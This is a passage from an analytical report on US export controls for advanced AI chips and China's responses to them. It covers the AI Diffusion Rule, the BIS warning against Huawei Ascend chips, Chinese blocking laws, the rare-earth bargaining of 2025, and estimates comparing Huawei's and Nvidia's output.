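MOFCOM responded on January 13. According to *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, MOFCOM said that the rule expanded long-arm jurisdiction and created obstacles to third parties' normal trade with China. The official news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Ministry* (2025), translated the first complaint as being about "extraterritorial jurisdiction".

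MOFCOM was right that the United States had extended its jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing had previously covered foreign-made chips only if they were bound for certain groups of countries. BIS replaced those groups with the word "worldwide". A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan for a data centre in Brazil now came under US rules, though neither the factory nor the customer was American and no Chinese company was involved.

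The claim about third parties' trade with China is weaker. Third parties could not lawfully supply these chips to China before the rule either, so the rule mostly interfered with their purchases from American companies. MOFCOM's best evidence is that applicants for validation had to tell BIS about their business with government and military organisations in embargoed countries. A data centre company in the Gulf that wanted 300,000 Nvidia chips might well have dropped a Chinese state customer to improve its chances, even if its work for that customer did not involve the chips.

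BIS answered this kind of objection in advance. It argued that it could not find the risky transactions without a requirement covering all transactions, and that the exceptions would let the harmless ones proceed. This is a reasonable defence of collecting information about sales, but it explains less well why BIS also needed a numerical limit on each country, since officials can refuse a suspicious application without a quota.

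### Overstretched national security

Both ministries accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. Guo added that the United States was politicising trade and technology and abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025).

To justify the rule on security grounds, BIS cited assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. These risks had little to do with any particular country's army. If a model can do those things, a theft from a friendly country is as dangerous as a sale to a hostile one. BIS therefore wrote that some risk remained even when the buyer had passed its checks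 and was in an allied country with strong export controls.

This reasoning supports tight security around the most advanced models and the clusters that train them, but the quotas are harder to explain this way. BIS set the same chip quota for India and Malta, although they do not present the same risk of diversion. The company limits, which kept each holder a year behind, make the most sense as a way to preserve a lead. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had a security responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

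BIS's answer to the charge of protecting a commercial lead was that delay would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the models spread. Even a year is useful for that. But the delay would apply to everyone outside the United States and the allied countries, including buyers with no connection to China, and it would benefit American companies whether or not anyone used the time to make models safer. China's charge is therefore more convincing against the quotas than against the control on weights.

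### Multilateral trade rules

MOFCOM called the rule a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules but did not name an article. The natural candidate is the most-favoured-nation rule, which China had already invoked in a WTO case that raised the same question of whether the security exception would excuse a breach. The AI Diffusion Rule also gave more countries grounds to complain. Polish companies faced limits on American chips that German companies did not, so Poland could also complain of discrimination. Its complaint was arguably better than China's, since nobody could plausibly describe sales to Poland as supplying a hostile military.

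### Haste and the advice of American industry

MOFCOM said the Biden administration had "turned a deaf ear" to American companies and industry groups that urged it to stop the measures, which they considered hasty, insufficiently discussed and excessive. This is an unusual objection for another country's commerce ministry, since it concerns how Washington treated American companies.

The facts partly support it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the rule without first proposing it for public comment, as the 2018 export control statute permits. By mid-May 2025, the Federal Register's record of the rule (BIS, 2025) showed 67 public comments, all submitted after the rule was adopted. BIS described a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, but these are all part of the government.

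On the other hand, BIS gave exporters 120 days before most of the requirements applied, and a year for some of the security conditions. The 2022 controls came with much less warning. The delay also weakens BIS's usual reason for skipping advance comment, which is that buyers would stockpile. BIS dealt with that danger by counting shipments towards the quotas from January. American companies evidently knew what was coming and had a chance to object, though BIS did not have to answer them. Oracle published a detailed attack on the plan on January 5, eight days before the rule appeared.

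### Harm to innovation and to American companies

MOFCOM also argued that the controls hindered innovation worldwide and damaged companies everywhere, including American ones. BIS accepted part of the premise, writing that the world could not get the full economic and social benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy companies outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips. It expected the exemptions and the validation scheme to allow this.

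Whether they would have done so depends mostly on how quickly BIS could have processed applications, which it never had to do. The rule would hardly have affected a buyer needing 1,000 H100s. A government planning a national computing centre with 90,000 H100s would have needed either a validated operator or a doubled quota, and the project would have used about nine-tenths of that quota. The rule would therefore have harmed a fairly small number of very large projects, which also bring Nvidia and the American cloud companies the most revenue.

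Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst interviewed by Global Times, predicted that dividing the market would shrink demand for American chips and in effect hand the market to others. He also said that Chinese network operators and some computing centres already used domestic chips almost exclusively, and that the rule was unlikely to limit China's AI development. *Experts pan latest US export controls* (Fan, 2025) reported that Chinese experts expected the restrictions to push companies to invest more in their own chips. These arguments are in tension with the official complaint, because the rule would do China little harm if it had largely stopped relying on American chips. The shortage that IFP described suggests that Ma was too optimistic, and the ministries' anger suggests that they thought so too.

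### A world divided into tiers

The Foreign Ministry made an argument that MOFCOM had not. Guo called AI "humanity's common asset" and accused the United States of splitting the world into tiers to maintain its supremacy. He said the rule's real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to progress in science and development. He contrasted this with Chinese initiatives, including a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

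Guo exaggerated when he said that the United States was barring access to everyone outside a favoured group. Countries with quotas could still buy tens of thousands of chips, and few developing countries had plans that would have exceeded the limit. BIS also did not sort countries simply by wealth, since wealthy countries such as Singapore, Israel and Switzerland had quotas too.

The 18 allied countries are all rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let the quota countries develop any AI model "short of the frontier". A Brazilian company with enough money and talent to build a frontier model would have needed American permission to train it in a validated data centre at home. This was a real restriction on development, and BIS justified it by the danger of the models, not by anything Brazil had done. Guo's argument is much weaker for China,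 which makes its own chips and was treated the same under the rule as before. Including China among the victims let Beijing speak for about 120 other countries on a question where its own case was harder to defend.

### What Nvidia, Oracle and the quota countries wanted

Both ministries cited American industry to support their objections, and much of what the companies said matches the Chinese statements. In the statement that Global Times quoted, Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said that it threatened innovation and growth worldwide. Ken Glueck, executive vice president of Oracle, which rents out computing power, similarly wrote that the rule did more to achieve "extreme regulatory overreach" than to protect the interests of the United States and its partners.

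Some of this was overstated. Nvidia said the rule would control technology already available in ordinary gaming computers, but BIS had extended an existing exception so that chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres could go to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence. A chip in gaming hardware could be powerful enough to fall under the control and still qualify for that exception. Nvidia also had a large commercial interest in the outcome, as did Oracle, which would have had to distribute its data centres according to the 75 and 7 percent limits.

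The companies and the ministries disagreed about what the rule meant for China. Nvidia complained that it was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" but would do nothing for American security, whereas Guo thought the hostility to China was real. Oracle's Glueck warned that the United States was probably handing most of the world market for AI chips to "our Chinese competitors". Oracle saw this as the rule's worst consequence, though it would have been a great commercial success for Huawei. The companies wanted to sell more American chips in more countries, which would have made it harder for China to build an export market. MOFCOM quoted their complaints about haste and excessive regulation but left out their fear of Chinese competition.

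Morrison Foerster reports that US partners and allies also protested about the rule's effects. A country under quotas could seek better treatment by asking Washington either to abandon the tiers, as China did, or to place it among the allied countries. Joining the allied group would have meant accepting strict controls on China and helping to enforce them. Poland or Singapore could therefore agree with Beijing that the quotas were unfair without wanting Chinese companies to have more Nvidia chips.

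| Objection | Chinese ministries | Nvidia and Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| BIS acted hastily or regulated too much | Yes, citing American industry | Yes |
| The rule harms innovation and American companies | Yes | Yes |
| The rule helps Chinese chipmakers | Not mentioned | Yes, in Oracle's view, as a danger |
| The rule is an attempt to hold China back | Yes | Nvidia considered the anti-China purpose a pretence |
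| Controls on third countries violate trade rules | Yes | Not part of their quoted statements |

### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) points out that this announcement did not itself repeal the rule, which would stay in the regulations until BIS published a formal rescission. BIS also promised to issue a replacement later.

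Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS gave three reasons for rescinding the rule: it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations. The first two closely resemble what Nvidia and Oracle had said in January, and the third reflects the complaints of the quota countries. Under Biden, BIS had estimated that the rule would add about 800 filings. That seems low for a worldwide licensing system, and it leaves out the cost of meeting the security conditions.

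Kessler called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted foreign countries while keeping it from adversaries. He was therefore rejecting the rule's treatment of friendly countries, not the restrictions on China. On the same day, BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, which Beijing took as a new provocation.

Washington dropped the rule only days after American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva for the first round of the 2025 tariff talks, but the compliance deadline is a simpler explanation for the timing than a concession to China. BIS had decided in January that exporters would have to comply from May 15, so any administration that disliked the rule had to act by then. It would also have been strange to accompany a favour to Beijing with the warning about Huawei.

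The decision did not permit any additional sales to China, because the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers came from earlier rules. China benefited indirectly, since the planned checks on buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf did not come into force. Morrison Foerster attributes the pressure for the decision to industry and to US partners and allies, and neither Kessler's stated reasons nor the accounts by Nextgov and the law firms mention a Chinese demand. A private exchange in Geneva remains possible, but there is no public record or other evidence of one, and the objections of American companies and friendly governments are enough to explain the decision.

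Chinese competition may have influenced US policy more than Chinese diplomacy did. Oracle's warning about losing the world market to Chinese chips gave a government hostile to Beijing a reason to allow freer sales to other countries. The Trump administration's stated plan to spread American AI among trusted countries followed the same reasoning.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. When BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, the part that MOFCOM had condemned as long-arm jurisdiction.

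## The May 2025 warning against Huawei's AI chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Earlier disputes had mostly been about what Chinese companies could get from abroad, but this warning covered chips that a Chinese company had designed, even when a Chinese customer ran them in China. It came one day after the two governments announced a tariff truce, which China soon accused the United States of breaking.

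### From the Geneva truce to the threat of lawsuits

Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng met in Geneva on May 10 and 11, and on May 12 the two governments published a joint statement cutting tariffs for 90 days. *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'* (Bodeen, 2025) reports that American tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 145 to 30 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods from 125 to 10 percent.

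In its first press release on Huawei's AI chips, BIS said that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Bloomberg's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips*. The guidance is dated May 13, but *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, dates the notice to May 7. The difference matters because a notice issued on May 7 would have preceded the trade truce and so could not have broken it.

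On May 15, MOFCOM (2025) called the announcement a typical example of "non-market, unilateral coercion". The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated the charge that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025)). By then BIS had revised its press release, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on May 16. The new version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips and omits the phrase "anywhere in the world".

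The revision made little legal difference. BIS withdrew a flat statement that users were breaking the law, but it kept the threat of penalties and still applied the warning worldwide. The guidance document, unlike the original press release about it, had already referred to risk, and it gives notice to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad".

MOFCOM noticed this and said on May 19 that the guidance was still discriminatory. It said China had told American officials, through the channel set up in Geneva, that the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached there. It also accused Washington of trying to interfere with how Chinese companies use Chinese chips inside China, CGTN reported. On May 21 it threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measure.

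The dispute widened on May 30, when Donald Trump declared that China had "totally violated" its agreement with the United States. MOFCOM responded on June 2 by accusing the United States of violations, citing the chip guidance, a halt in sales of chip design software to China, and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

### Why using a Chinese chip in China could break US law

The reasoning in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) begins with the foreign direct product rule. Huawei and its suppliers probably used American software or machines, so an advanced Huawei chip is likely subject to US export controls, even if it is made in Shanghai.

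A transfer of such an item within one country can require a licence. BIS gives the examples of the designer sending its files to the factory and the factory sending back the finished chips. A licence may also have been required because one of the parties was on the Entity List, as Huawei is. BIS concludes that there is a "high probability" that a licence was needed, and that if BIS didn't grant one, making the chip probably involved a violation of US export controls.

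The customer becomes liable through General Prohibition 10, a US export rule that works somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing of a related violation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that the regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation. BIS has now publicly announced that the probability is high, which makes it harder for a customer to claim that it knew nothing about the maker's licences. Hughes Hubbard describes the guidance as the first of its kind.

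BIS could, for example, treat a Chengdu hospital group's use of a server with Ascend 910C chips as a violation, even if the group had never dealt with an American company and the server had never left China. Under the guidance, violations can lead to fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS would struggle to collect a fine in Chengdu, but it could cut the group off from American goods.

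BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but said they were only examples. The warning covers any chip above the control threshold if the company that designed or made it has its headquarters or parent company in China or another embargoed country. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800.

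A customer can overcome the presumption by confirming with its supplier that BIS authorised both transfers. According to the law firm Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), this is likely to be difficult in practice, and the usual licence exceptions do not help. The only parties BIS promised not to act against are those that obtain a chip solely to test its capabilities.

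MOFCOM called the American reasoning a set of "baseless pretexts". That claim is hard to defend for the 910C. A teardown found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the research group Epoch AI. TSMC has needed a BIS licence to make such chips for Huawei since 2020. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so the American case against it depends on the American software and machines used to make it. The guidance gives no evidence about any individual chip. BIS presumes a violation and leaves the customer to disprove it, although the customer took no part in Huawei's dealings with the factory and may have no way to find out about them. This is a fair ground for complaint even if BIS is usually right about the facts.

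### The right to develop

In its May 21 statement, MOFCOM said the United States was denying other nations the right to develop advanced chips and industries such as AI (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Foreign Minister Wang Yi had spoken the day before of China's own "legitimate right to development". On May 22, MOFCOM (2025) added that the controls violated international law, without naming a treaty.

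Guo Jiakun had made a similar argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, but it was weak in China's case because China makes its own chips. The Ascend guidance targeted those chips. A country that cannot buy a foreign product can normally build a substitute, but under BIS's theory, a Chinese company may not buy an H100 without a licence and may not use the nearest Chinese equivalent either.

The American reply is that nobody has forbidden China to develop chips. BIS claims authority over Huawei's chips because their makers used American technology, and the rule would not cover a powerful chip made without it. That is correct, but it helps Huawei little for now because almost no one can make an advanced chip without American technology. The objection therefore returns to the long-arm jurisdiction dispute over whether BIS was enforcing terms that Huawei had evaded or claiming the power to regulate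 a sale between two Chinese companies.

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. The warning is more likely to have deterred buyers elsewhere, such as a Malaysian data centre that depends on American suppliers for the rest of its business, so MOFCOM's complaint on behalf of "other nations" has some merit in their case.

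### What the Geneva statement covers

In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), both governments promised to set up a channel for further talks. The other American promises are about tariffs. The United States agreed to suspend 24 percentage points of its April 2 tariff for 90 days, keep the remaining 10 points, and remove the increases it had added on April 8 and 9. China agreed to matching cuts and promised to lift or pause the non-tariff retaliatory measures it had adopted since April 2.

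Neither the statement nor its Chinese version mentions export controls, chips or Huawei. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* prints the two together, and the commitments match. China made the only commitment that goes beyond tariffs, apart from the shared promise to keep talking. Issuing the guidance therefore did not put the United States in violation of the agreement as written.

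MOFCOM accordingly accused Washington of violating the "consensus" reached in Geneva, a looser term that could include the preamble, where the two governments promise to proceed in a spirit of "mutual opening, continued communication, cooperation, and mutual respect". On June 2 it said that the measures also violated a consensus from a January 17 phone call between Xi Jinping and Trump, according to Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025). It is even harder to check what the two leaders agreed on that call.

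American negotiators may have given some private assurance about new controls, but MOFCOM would have had every reason to cite one and never did in these statements. Its complaint about timing is stronger. The US promised mutual respect on Monday and on Tuesday warned the world against using China's most important AI chip, so a protest was to be expected. BIS could answer that it was only explaining rules already in force, but companies had never before faced a presumption like this one.

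The Geneva text also left room for an American grievance. China had imposed export controls on rare earths on April 4, two days after the cut-off date in its promise about countermeasures. When a reporter asked on May 15 whether China would lift them, the MOFCOM spokeswoman did not say. The tariff truce nevertheless lasted through the summer. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended it for 90 days from August 12, and China repeated its promise about non-tariff countermeasures.

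### China's anti-sanctions law and blocking rules

The legal threat of May 21 relied on the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state has imposed on Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court to stop it and get compensation. A March 2025 State Council order also lets officials summon violators for talks and require them to correct their conduct, as Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains.

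Neither text defines "implement or assist". If a Chinese company stopped buying Ascend chips, a court would have to decide whether it was afraid of BIS or had postponed a project. Geopolitechs raises the question of whether even a contract clause requiring a supplier to follow the US guidance, or a risk assessment prompted by it, would count as assistance.

The courts had given companies little help by May 2025. The only publicly known case involved a Chinese company that had built an oil storage and water treatment module for a European client. After the US Treasury sanctioned the company over Russia, the client refused to pay the nearly 100 million yuan it owed. The company sued in China, and the client eventually obtained a Treasury licence and paid. The lawsuit worked only because the Treasury was willing to issue that licence. A company that wanted to use Ascend chips without risk would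 likewise need permission from BIS.

MOFCOM's blocking rules, also from 2021, forbid compliance with a foreign measure only once MOFCOM has issued a prohibition order against it. The order binds foreigners in China as well as Chinese people and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. MOFCOM can fine those who disobey but can also grant exemptions, according to the law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, by contrast, needs no prior order and, as Geopolitechs notes, has no system of waivers.

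Suppose a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai rents Ascend 910C servers for the voice assistant in its cars. If it keeps using them, BIS could act against it, and perhaps against a parent company that depends on American software. If it cancels the contract and cites the guidance, the owner of the servers can sue in Shanghai under Article 12. Its safest course is probably to cancel without mentioning the guidance and give a commercial reason, which makes the Chinese law hard to enforce.

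He Weiwen, of the Beijing think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, thought the threat was new because it covered third parties who followed the US advisory, whereas earlier Chinese measures had targeted specific American companies (Chen, in *China vows to use anti-sanctions law*).

A company that BIS penalised could argue in an American court that Chinese law had left it no choice. This defence worked in a US appeals court for Chinese vitamin C producers accused of fixing prices, after MOFCOM confirmed that Chinese export policy had required their conduct. Geopolitechs doubts that it would work against a BIS penalty, since the US government would invoke national security and judges usually defer to the government on that.

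### The first prohibition order and the regulations of 2026

MOFCOM did not issue a prohibition order under the blocking rules against the Ascend guidance in 2025. It first used those rules on May 2, 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that Washington linked to trade with Iran. In 2025 it did open an investigation into whether US chip measures, including the export controls, discriminate against China (MOFCOM).

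The difference between the cases may explain the choice. Sanctions on a refinery work only if banks, shippers and customers obey them, and an order can reach many of those through their business in China. An order on Ascend chips would have changed little inside China, where companies were already using the chips despite the guidance. It would also have forced foreign companies to choose sides while the two governments were negotiating.

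In April 2026 China's State Council issued broader regulations, the Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Order 835), a week after a related order on supply chain security. The Ministry of Justice first used Order 835 on May 15, when it prohibited cooperation with an EU investigation into subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Debevoise notes that China took about a month to use Order 835, compared with five years for the 2021 rules.

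| Chinese law | What creates the duty | Who must obey | First known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 12 | A discriminatory foreign restriction | Any organisation or individual | Lawsuit over the unpaid oil storage module |
| 2021 blocking rules | A MOFCOM prohibition order | Chinese parties, including foreign companies' subsidiaries in China | US sanctions on refineries, May 2, 2026 |
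| Order 835 | An official finding of improper jurisdiction | Any organisation or individual, arguably also outside China | EU investigation of Nuctech, May 15, 2026 |

Order 835 fits the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction more closely than the older laws do, because it deals directly with foreign jurisdiction. If the Ministry of Justice made a finding against the Ascend guidance, it could tell companies in third countries to ignore BIS. It is unclear how the ministry would enforce that against a company with no business in China.

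### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

On May 19 MOFCOM also predicted that American protectionism would end up hurting American technology companies, saying, "Tripping others up won't make you run faster." *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips* (Wang and Ma, 2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed, calling the controls "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. The research company TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 40 percent in 2025.

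Huang had chips to sell, but the loss of business was real. It is weaker evidence that Chinese chips had caught up, because a seller who may not offer its best products will lose market share whatever its rivals can do. A Huawei executive went much further in 2025 and said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 do not bear him out:

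| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, in trillions | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory speed, in terabytes per second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) |

Huawei's computing output is thus just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within the range Epoch AI considers plausible. The comparison uses TPP, which leaves out memory and software. Counting Nvidia's better software would widen its lead, while counting memory would narrow it. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

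The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, makes the more sweeping claim in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That does not fit Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times 880,000 is 88 million H100 equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

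Part of Huawei's output also depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects that its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has relied on TSMC for processors too, including many of those in the 910C. The 910C scores about 0.76 of an H100, and the newer Ascend 950 only about half. Epoch AI thinks the score probably fell because Huawei shrank the processor, since SMIC would have produced too many defective ones at the old size.

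The US controls both help and hinder Huawei. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send Chinese customers to Huawei and give Beijing a reason to subsidise it, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can deliver. MOFCOM's prediction covers only the first effect. The second was evidently strong in 2026, since Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand even though Nvidia had largely been kept out of the market.

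Production figures cannshow how large Huawei's output would have been without the controls. Chinese companies might have kept buying from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with few customers, or Huawei might have ordered better chips from TSMC and sold far more. The comparison is harder still because Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry anyway and later held back purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed.

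*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster development plan that Huawei presented in September 2026, but still forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The forecast assumes that China will not make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, before then. If China did so earlier, that would be the best evidence yet for MOFCOM's view.

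### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

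Cottier and Bye could not see the chips, so they estimated Horinger's computing capacity from satellite images. They counted cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, then assumed each building was filled with the Ascend models that Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. This comparison does not measure the overall gap between China and the United States, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, some of them abroad. If the estimate is right, Horinger runs entirely on 910B and 910C chips, both of which BIS had named in its guidance.

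People in the Chinese industry have been less confident than MOFCOM. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described them as playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, with computing power as the central problem. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote in October that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, "cannot buy the compute it needs". This shortage is consistent with Chinese models being close to American ones, which the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

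DeepSeek has nevertheless shown that Ascend chips can do demanding work. On December 1, 2026, it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, and said that the system was already handling large-scale user traffic. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), half of all requests began receiving an answer within 277 milliseconds, and text then appeared at about 138 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. Much of the speed comes from caching, because the system had already processed and stored 97 percent of the input, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens in an average request.

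Those results concern running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips working together than training a new one. There is less evidence on training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to test. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as only beginning to power training runs.

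DeepSeek's code may matter more to MOFCOM's prediction than its speed figures. Nvidia's position depends partly on how much AI software is written for its chips, and DeepSeek has publicly released its code for Ascend (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Each developer that switches to Huawei leaves tools that help the next one, and some might not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifted the controls.

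## Export controls exchanged for rare earths in London and Busan, 2025

The Geneva truce of May 2025 was about tariffs, but a month later export controls were the main subject of the talks. In London in June, the United States agreed to lift restrictions on chip-design software and other goods, and China agreed to license more exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for very strong magnets. In Busan in October, the United States suspended a rule that BIS had described as necessary for national security, and China suspended rare earth controls that closely resembled American ones. Neither agreement changed the restrictions on advanced AI chips.

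### The London exchange

Two years earlier, the US had refused to negotiate over export controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to Beijing in August 2023 and said there was "no room to compromise or negotiate" on security restrictions, according to Semafor's *U.S. Commerce secretary seeks ‘stable’ economic relationship with China* (2023). Chinese officials still asked her to loosen the technology controls, and she answered, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," according to Outlook Business' *US Commerce Secretary Rejects Chinese Appeal To Ease Export Controls*.

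China had much more to bargain with by 2025. On April 4 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. American manufacturers started shutting down operations because they lacked supplies, and China maintained the pressure after the Geneva talks by delaying licences, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

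The Trump administration answered with restrictions of its own. BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they now needed licences to sell China chip-design software, which engineers use to lay out and check circuits. The three companies had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for this software. BIS also restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics, jet engine parts and nuclear equipment. It cited security, telling Cadence that its shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use and justifying the ethane restrictions by military-civil fusion. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the purpose differently on television, saying that the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports both the official reasons and his remark.

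Negotiators met in London on June 9 and 10, and the two governments settled the details later that month. The law firm HSF Kramer and The Standard's *As trade war truce with China holds US lifts curbs* describe what followed:

| US restriction | Position in early July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Lifted on July 2 |
| Ethane | Lifted on July 2 |
| Jet engines and parts | Reported lifted on July 3 |
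| Nuclear equipment | Unclear |
| Warning against Huawei's Ascend chips | Still in place |

China promised less in return. MOFCOM said China would approve export applications that met its legal requirements and the United States would cancel a series of restrictions, according to RTHK's *China, US 'reach agreement on trade deal framework'* (2025). Beijing therefore kept its licensing system and could slow the supply again. According to a Reuters report summarised by Firstpost, Beijing also had not agreed to license certain magnets for American fighter jets and missiles, and its negotiators appeared to link rare earths to AI chips. Washington kept its restrictions on those chips.

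A source familiar with the US government's discussions told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate" and expected to return to the position of February or March. If the source is right, BIS imposed the new restrictions mainly to trade them away, and the security reasons it gave the companies were largely a pretext. This is better evidence for China's charge that the US overstretches national security than anything in the AI chip rules. It is weak evidence about the chip rules, however, because BIS introduced those in 2022 without asking for a concession.

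Both sides had used considerable coercion to reach the result. MOFCOM welcomed it and said that "coercion and pressure will lead nowhere", according to China Daily.

### The affiliates rule

On September 29, two weeks after another round of talks in Madrid, BIS issued the affiliates rule to close the gap that had let unlisted subsidiaries buy controlled goods. BIS argued that listed companies could evade the restrictions by setting up new firms, which BIS then had to find and list one at a time (Federal Register, 2025). In applying the 50 percent threshold, BIS added together the direct and indirect stakes of all listed owners.

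BIS gives an example with four companies. Company A is on the Entity List, and officials presume they will deny licenses for sales to it. Company B is also listed, but officials review licenses for sales to it case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent stake brings C under the restrictions, and officials apply A's stricter policy to it. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, even though the listed companies' indirect share of D is only 25 percent.

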